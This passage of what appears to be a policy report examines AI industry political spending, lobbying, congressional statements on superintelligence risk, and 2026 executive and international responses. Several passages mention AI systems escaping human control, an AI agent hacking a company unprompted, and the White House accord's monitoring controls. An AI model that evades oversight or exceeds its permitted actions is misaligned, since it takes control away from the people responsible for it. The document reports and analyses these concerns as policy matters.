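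The AI networks took even fewer risks in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The main exception was South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

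Graham's defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that the money arrived in the final weeks, as the seat began to look vulnerable. How often a group's candidates win depends partly on whether it backs favourites or candidates already in trouble.

The national swing to the Democrats explains the November results more simply than AI policy does, though Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's.

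Still, the networks may care less about these seats than about influencing the lawmakers who are watching. Kovacevich describes the spending as a signal that politicians who push regulation without consulting the industry can expect Leading the Future to attack them, while those who lead on safety can expect Public First's help. Fairshake spent about $200 million in 2024, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies pegged to assets such as the dollar. Other industries noticed this sequence, though it doesn't prove that the money caused the law.

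This kind of threat works by stopping bills before the public hears about them, so election results can't fully measure its effect. But it works only if politicians believe it. Lasher promised on election night to take no cues from either AI company, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied the White House over an AI transparency bill, won his June race for the state Senate. In October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

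### What the advertisements were about

Many of the ads never mentioned AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the same network sent opposite messages to different voters. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also adjusted their tone on Trump to suit the audience.

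The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned to copy the crypto industry's approach and talk about other subjects, such as immigration and the economy. Some ads did discuss AI, including an early one against Bores that attacked the "chaotic patchwork" of state AI rules. When an ad is about immigration, the candidate's victory isn't evidence of what voters think of AI, and the ad's influence on AI policy depends on the candidate knowing who paid for it.

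### Whether AI money costs a candidate votes

Before the election, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Roughly three-quarters of them, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives, according to Common Dreams (2026). About 85% were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending to influence the midterms.

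Guardrails Action campaigns for strong AI regulation, and its director, Shaunna Thomas, also founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes candidates supported by the industry. The poll's sponsors therefore had an interest in showing that AI money is politically damaging. The poll also found that about 72% of respondents were concerned about spending by AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. Much of the reaction is probably to outside money in general, and the part specific to AI looks closer to the 13-point difference.

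"Less likely to support" is also a weak measure of how people will vote. A Democrat who would never vote for a Republican can truthfully say that AI money makes her less likely to support one. The question also tells respondents who the donors are, whereas a real voter has to learn this from an opponent's campaign. Andrews did give South Carolina voters that kind of message, but one race in a Democratic landslide can't show how many votes the message changed.

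### Lobbying in Washington

Campaign spending largely stops after an election, but lobbying continues while Congress writes the law. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to an analysis by the campaign-finance group Issue One reported by NPR. That total overstates their spending on AI safety, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on privacy, competition and many other issues.

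The specialist AI developers spend less, but their spending is growing quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly double. At that rate the two would spend about $10 million in a year, roughly what Leading the Future spent on the general election.

The RAISE Act shows why a bill's wording can matter more to a company than which candidate wins. CNBC reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded legislators to weaken the act's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties before it became law. Leading the Future then supported the final version, so both the group and its opponents could say they supported New York's AI law. But the group still spent millions to defeat Bores for having pushed the stronger version.

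### Companies that ask for limits

Anthropic's July statement called for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

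One reading is that binding rules have become more feasible. The companies face a collective-action problem because each might prefer to slow down but fear losing customers to a rival if it did so alone. A law that binds all of them removes that fear, so a company can sincerely ask for limits it won't adopt by itself. Some of their staff also want such limits. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million to Public First PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and protests by OpenAI employees apparently cost Leading the Future $25 million. Opponents of regulation also find it harder to argue that safety duties would destroy the industry when leading developers request them.

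On the other reading, the companies expect a law and want to write it. A national standard could replace stricter state laws, and large developers can afford audits that smaller rivals can't. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules while its president remained one of the largest donors to a network that favours light regulation. Strict rules could also suit Anthropic commercially, because it sells itself on safety.

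The evidence supports the first reading on whether Congress could pass some law, and the second on how strict that law would be. Even Carson told CNBC that he would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal approach. A clearer test will come when companies have to support or oppose a particular bill that specifies its penalties and its effect on state law.

Neither network campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They mostly disagree about how strong federal standards should be and whether states may go further. Supporters of a ban or a long pause therefore face Olson's problem without a wealthy company on their side.

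## What members of Congress say about superintelligence, and how high they rank it

*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) finds that by November 2026, 42 of the senators who will sit in the next Congress and 120 House members had made statements that took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Most of those statements required no sacrifice, and members have spent much less time and taken much less political risk on the issue than the statements might suggest.

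A member who ranks an issue highly will give something up for it. The usual signs, from cheapest to most expensive, are:

1. A remark in an interview or on social media, which commits the speaker to nothing.
2. A hearing question. Members usually get about five minutes each, so asking about superintelligence means not asking about something else.
3. A letter, which takes staff time and puts the member's signature under a request.
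4. A seat in a caucus, an informal group of members that can't advance a bill or issue a subpoena. Joining ties the member's name to the subject.
5. Co-sponsorship of a bill, which commits the member to a text that opponents can attack line by line.
6. Committee time. A chair who gives AI a hearing has fewer left for other subjects.
7. A campaign built on the issue, which uses up speeches and advertising that could have gone to the cost of living.

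The order is rough, because the political risk also depends on who is acting. A Republican who calls for regulation against President Trump's wishes may risk more than a Democrat who co-sponsors a bill that her whole party likes.

### Questions about a second race

On 25 June 2025, Mark Beall told the House committee on competition with China that the United States was in two AI races. Beall is a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He described the familiar race for commercial and military advantage and a second race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time and our own creation" in his written statement. He said nobody could win the second race, only survive it, and suggested a deal with China if each side could verify what the other was doing.

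Several members took up the theme. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's top Democrat, played a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army "that has broken loose from human control", according to the transcript from the U.S. Congress (2025). Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes both. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence.)

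The quotations give a misleading picture of the hearing. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through it member by member and shows that most of the discussion was about chip smuggling, market share and beating China. Tokuda asked two other questions first and left no time for an answer on superintelligence. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Members who take superintelligence seriously may therefore want the country to build it faster.

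Ten months later, on 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office, describes worries ranging from chatbots handling government data to fake pornography and energy use. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of ITIF, the think tank that criticized AI polling, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

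Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's top Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put guardrails in place. The reporter found the meeting unusually anxious, but Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's factories to Star Trek and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms.

### How many members have spoken

Two people have used AI models to review the public statements of every member of Congress. *What Washington says about AGI* (Roe, January 2026) used Anthropic's Claude to search for each member's statements and OpenAI's GPT-4o to score them. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and Claude found no substantial quotation about AI for 151 members.

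Roe found no clear partisan split in which members of Congress took AGI seriously, but the parties differed in what they feared. His list names 21 members: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. He describes Sanders and nine of the Democrats as at least partly concerned about safety. He describes only four of the Republicans that way, and the other six as mainly or entirely concerned with winning a race against China.

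The scores are noisy, as Roe acknowledges. He checked the quotations and some of the scores, and found few errors. But he quotes Burlison as saying that AI is "likely to become one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which a person could say without expecting AGI. Roe counts Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, as worried about safety, but the line he quotes, about "the transhumanist revolution", sounds more like a moral objection to changing human nature than a fear of losing control.

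Amram's November count builds on Roe's. Claude graded every member, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators, but checked the House less thoroughly. Amram counts members with an A or B as taking catastrophic risk seriously, which gives 162 members, about 30% of Congress.

The two counts measured different things, so they don't show that concern grew eightfold in ten months. Roe counted people who took AGI seriously, while Amram counted people who took catastrophic risk seriously. Someone who only fears that terrorists will use a chatbot to make a virus could be on Amram's list but not Roe's. Amram also counted members of the incoming Congress. Still, a great deal happened between the two counts, and some of the increase is surely real.

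A third count covers attitudes to AI in general. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorts the roughly 255 members for whom there was enough material as positive, negative or mixed. The reporter then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, so at least some labels had a check that the AI-graded counts lack. The results were "strikingly partisan", according to the headline.

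All of these counts record what members have said. None of them measures how members rank AI against health care, prices or immigration, and a member who has made one alarming remark counts the same as one who talks about little else.

### The week after Jacob Coxon resigned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. His posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who remained at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, though he said current models posed relatively little risk.

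Lawmakers had heard warnings from AI company staff before. In early August, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies had asked the government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. But The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation drew a broader response, including from members who rarely say much about AI. Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal spending, called for new rules, as did Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, both possible presidential candidates. Kelly wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously".

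Fewer Republicans joined in. The most important was Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, because he chairs the Commerce Committee, which oversees the department that houses the government's AI testers. On the television programme *The View* he called Coxon's posts "highly concerning" and recalled Elon Musk telling him that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10–20%. That same week, Cruz said he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones, according to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*. He opposes a halt, arguing that if the government shut down the industry, China would catch up in six months and the United States would have no means of defending itself.

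Much of the response consisted of existing proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called Coxon's posts "exhibit number 739" for passing his AI Kill Switch Act, which he had introduced in July. Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He had already raised loss of control in late 2025, in the article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. There he described a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton and asked whether AI threatened "human control of the planet", the last question on his list, after jobs, democracy, relationships, the environment and war.

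Some members also took action. Hawley told OpenAI that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face breach, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent the company questions. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI, though she risked little by asking because the Speaker is unlikely to grant it.

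The resignation may also have helped produce a bill. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that the resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill from Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. That can't be the full explanation, because Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while". Coxon more likely gave the senators a reason to hurry. He was warning about AI systems that improve themselves, whereas Klobuchar and Cruz emphasized the danger of people using AI for nuclear or biological attacks.

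On 15 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to House leaders asking them to "immediately take up legislation" on AI oversight, security and transparency. "The Congress may not receive another warning shot," they wrote, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. But the House was about to leave until after the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled the last day of votes. Two days before the letter, Johnson had told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people developing the technology, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. His view mattered more that month than the letter did because the Speaker largely decides what reaches the floor.

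### The new caucus

House Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and House Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. Beyer had led the September letter, and Moran had asked about AI systems doing their own research at the 2025 hearing. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security as the main risks. The caucus plans to have developers, experts and officials brief members when an incident occurs. It also wants to give a say to members who don't sit on the committees that write AI bills.

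Besides the three chairs, the caucus has 26 founding members. Seven are Republicans, three of whom represent Utah. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the number of Republicans notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

Membership is a poor indicator of which limits someone wants. Whitesides favours targeted rules and rejects what he calls the "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. But the members also include Greg Casar and Ro Khanna, who both back the bill to ban superintelligence, and the Republican Jay Obernolte, who wants a federal safety law that would override some state laws.

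Six of the ten people who signed the September letter also joined the caucus at its launch. Together, the letter and the caucus involve 33 House members, or about 8% of the chamber, compared with the 120 who Amram says take catastrophic risk seriously. Some of the others may not have been asked yet, and the caucus may grow. But the overlap suggests that a small group has been responsible for most of the activity.

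Co-sponsorship is also low. The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's bill for audits and incident reports, had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Where the committee time went

Committee time is harder to get than signatures, and the AI bills that got it in 2026 were mostly not about catastrophic risk. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan split their large AI package into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. According to Saxena, the bills that cleared the House Science Committee came from a package that also covered research funding, classroom teaching and workforce programmes. The safety rules for frontier developers went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing there in November.

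In the Senate, Cruz's committee had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months when Coxon resigned, according to Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, a critic quoted in Common Dreams. Williams said the committee's top priority was a bill on college sports. Committees often announce hearings only a week or so ahead, so an empty calendar is weaker evidence of the committee's priorities than it may seem, though it fits with what happened next. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data centre costs.

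The new Democratic chairs may use their time differently, but superintelligence isn't what they have talked about most. Lau and colleagues describe a tracker of investigations promised by lawmakers, whose topics include AI companies, Nvidia and chips, data centres, surveillance, the White House's ties to industry, Elon Musk and the Federal Communications Commission. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised to investigate the Trump administration and the leaders of Nvidia, whose chip sales to China had become a scandal in November. Crowell & Moring put data centres first and frontier safety second in their forecast of the legislative agenda.

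Committee chairs have practical reasons to begin with oversight. A committee can investigate the administration without the president's signature, which a safety law would normally need. Investigations may also help AI safety indirectly by showing how companies handled safety incidents, and Democrats and outside groups have already named the disclosure of such incidents as a subject for investigation. So starting with subpoenas doesn't prove that the chairs care little about loss of control. Senator Maria Cantwell, for instance, signed a statement demanding answers about Nvidia, but her AI framework would also require developers to report any loss of control over autonomous agents and any unsafe recursive self-improvement.

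A dispute over a new committee is a better test of how high members rank the issue. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI and challenged Schumer for the leadership, but lost on 1 December. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in that vote, and Schumer hasn't said whether he supports the idea.

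A select committee might not achieve much. Hindustan Times notes that earlier working groups and special committees on AI never got beyond basic proposals and road maps. Still, committee chairs who thought superintelligence was the country's most urgent problem would presumably care less about who handled it.

### Three new members

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, goes further than almost anyone now in Congress. His framework would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, create an independent AI safety agency and make companies report breaches, according to Crowell & Moring. Candidates publish platforms on many subjects, so this one shows that he was willing to be associated with a ban, but not that he made it central to his campaign or that voters chose him for it.

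William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, came closer to building a campaign on AI. He campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. This combination suggests one way that strict limits could gain a supporter in Congress, with voters who are angry about a data centre electing someone who also wants to halt AI development. It is hard to tell, though, which of the two positions he would fight for if he had to choose.

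Scott Wiener of California has spent the most time on the issue. As a state legislator, he wrote several of California's AI laws. He now proposes federal safety standards that independent bodies would verify, with fines for violations and protection for whistleblowers. His proposals are milder than El-Sayed's, but he has more experience getting an AI bill through a legislature whose members have other priorities.

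In 2027 they will be new members with little influence over which bills a committee takes up, so they will depend on the committee chairs, as other members do.

### How members learn what voters want

Members hear from constituents through calls, emails and town meetings, and read polls that others show them. Their staff sort most of the messages and meet most of the lobbyists. The campaign group ControlAI says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials in support of prohibiting superintelligence, and has given over 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff. If all the messages had gone to Congress, that would be about 360 per member. Far fewer people may have sent them, because one person can write to two senators and a representative.

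Messages like these show an office whether anyone cares enough to write, which polls usually miss. They are a poor guide to what the average voter thinks, though, and politicians seem to be misled by who contacts them. For a study published in 2018, the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron used surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 state legislative politicians estimated how many of their constituents supported various policies. They compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were further off. One likely reason was that Republican citizens had been contacting their legislators more.

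Congressional staff make similar mistakes. In a 2019 study, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior aides and found that they systematically misjudged opinion in their own districts and states, and tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged opinion more.

Neither study asked about AI. If the same pattern holds for AI, the industry's lobbying could lead some offices to underestimate support for safety rules, and the error would probably be largest among Republicans. An aide who mostly hears from technology companies and the White House might not realize how strongly Republican voters prefer mandatory standards to no regulation.

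But ignorance of public opinion can't explain most of the inaction. Whitesides said at the launch of the caucus that Americans were "rightly concerned", and Sanders cited a poll on banning superintelligence the day after Coxon resigned. Members can know that voters want limits and still doubt that opposing limits would lose them many votes. The midterms didn't settle whether it would. More than half of voters in the exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice, but the question didn't separate frontier safety from data centres.

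In a field experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Emails that told a story or offered expert information got more legislators to follow links to further material than more neutral emails did. The stories worked about as well as the expert information, even though AI is a technical subject.

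The response to Coxon fits that result, since a young man giving up his job is a better story than a statement with 1,100 signatures. The comparison is imperfect, because he resigned after a summer of hacking incidents and his posts spread far more widely than the statement. Following a link also takes less effort than making a remark, so the experiment can't show what would persuade a committee chair to schedule a vote.

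## What presidents, ministers and other senior officials say, and what it commits them to

A Congress that wanted strict limits on superintelligence couldn't impose them alone. The president signs or vetoes bills, and his appointees decide how to use the powers a law gives them. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown but might choose not to. Any limit that covers China also needs the president, because the Senate can reject a treaty but can't negotiate one. Statements by presidents and ministers about losing control of AI therefore matter a great deal, if they predict what those officials will do.

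### The warnings of 2023

In 2023, senior officials often relayed other people's warnings about AI, which let them raise the subject without saying whether they believed the warnings. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council in July that AI's creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the CAIS statement on extinction in her yearly address to the European Parliament.

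Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October that in the most extreme and unlikely cases "there is even the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely". He named superintelligence as the kind of AI that might cause this. But he told people not to lose sleep over it, and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

On 1 November, at the summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration. They recognized "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned problems of control, but not extinction. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London that day, said some AI threats "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She argued that present harms, such as an old man losing his health cover because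 of a faulty algorithm, should also be called "existential".

### Vance and Trump

JD Vance, Harris's successor, took a different line two summits later, in Paris on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He sounded less certain in a *New York Times* interview that May, where he said he worried about advanced AI and had read a well-known scenario of how it could go wrong. Asked whether the United States could pause if it had to, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

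President Trump made his main remarks on limiting AI within two weeks in September 2026. On the 13th, the day after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down, reporters in Ireland asked him about it. He blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was needed but didn't name any. On the 22nd he told the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Four days later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared talk of everybody dying to climate change and other "hoaxes" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

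Trump named one safeguard, the Department of Justice, when he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" on 24 September, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The department announced a task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes with AI. The task force will also advise on bills that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

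Prosecution leaves a gap as a guard against loss of control, because it comes after the harm and most serious crimes require intent. If an AI agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, there may be no guilty person to charge. The task force also gives the department's leaders more say over which cases go ahead, since they can require prosecutors to notify them before opening an AI investigation or settling a case.

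### The White House accord

On 29 September, three days after his remark about brakes, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

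The one-page text commits each company to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that tests them again.
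4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports.

The accord's structure is similar to the one American public companies already have for their accounts, but for accounts the law requires the controls, a public body inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Business Standard points out that it also sets no single testing method and provides for no common, government-appointed auditor. A company could therefore satisfy it by choosing a lenient auditor and an easy test.

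The accord has since become somewhat more specific. CNA reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would implement the internal controls, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by that date. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding.

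The accord's signers wrote that governments might eventually have reason to turn its four layers into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That statement would help the sponsor of an audit bill, who could quote the president and six of the largest companies in the industry, but it would be of little use to a supporter of a pause, because the four layers don't limit what a company may build.

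### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

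The Force coordinates agencies but doesn't regulate companies. Under its charter, as described in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it is to review how the government learns of AI breaches and other incidents, and suggest better responses under existing powers. It also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what role the government should play. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, but it may be later, because Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the Force had formally adopted the charter.

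Clayton has called AI both an opportunity and a threat, but he sees moving fast as part of the response to the threat. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in remarks that Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reprints, because falling behind increases the danger from America's adversaries. That reasoning works for an attack by a foreign power, but not for loss of control if the leading system is the one that escapes.

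Ferguson of the FTC, who is on the Force, could give the accord some legal weight. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, which might include a developer that advertised an audit it never carried out, but Ferguson would have to want to bring such a case.

### The Security Council briefing

France brought AI company leaders before the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. The guests gave the gravest warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said the dangers were "real and imminent". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted better disclosure of incidents but disagreed with the tone, saying that "fear-based narratives"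 led to bad decisions, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

Amodei's proposals were milder than his warning. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also suggested common standards for testing models and international reporting of serious incidents. None of these proposals would limit how capable a model could become.

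The governments replied mainly with positions on who should set the rules:

| Country | Speaker | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Countries should share best practices and build their own expertise, without "a global regulatory scheme" |
| China | Fu Cong, UN ambassador | Stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation |
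| Britain | Ed Miliband, foreign secretary | Technology companies can't be left to protect the public; AI will be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | An international framework to regulate AI |

*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports the British and French replies. *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, reports that the meeting ended without an agreement or a shared limit on pace. It reports that Kratsios also said rapid progress was no reason to stop development or restrict it through new global structures. As a permanent member of the Security Council, the United States can veto any binding resolution, so the Council could adopt no international rules even if the other three governments favoured them.

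### The dialogue between the United States and China

Two days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. In the American text, the talks are called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the next exchange is due "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they are called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the exchange is due "in November 2026". The passages otherwise nearly match. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither commits either country to a limit.

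The leaders were less consistent about their aims. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But Fu had asked for stronger regulation the day before, and Xi said at the White House that both countries were responsible for keeping the technology under human control. After the visit, Trump also said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because the United States was ahead.

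By November the American side was describing more practical cooperation. In a speech before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons in 2024, the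 White House included it in its published account. The new understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is harder to hold either leader to it. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which goes beyond military use.

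The presidents discussed AI within the deadline, which could count as the promised exchange, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. In an earlier attempt, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks about AI, but officials met for them only once, in Geneva the following May.

Trump softened his language during the November trip. He said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). At the White House on 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails", a term he had mocked or brushed aside in September.

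Trump's speech to Asian and Pacific leaders on the 19th suggests the opposite, but reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing any form of "robust" regulation, while VOA gives the word as "globalist". Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out a strict American law, whereas opposing "globalist" regulation would rule out only international control. Without the recording, the safest reading is that he has become more open to mild rules but has not changed his position on slowing AI down.

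### What followed earlier warnings

If alarming speeches led to limits, laws should have followed the warnings that are now old enough to check.

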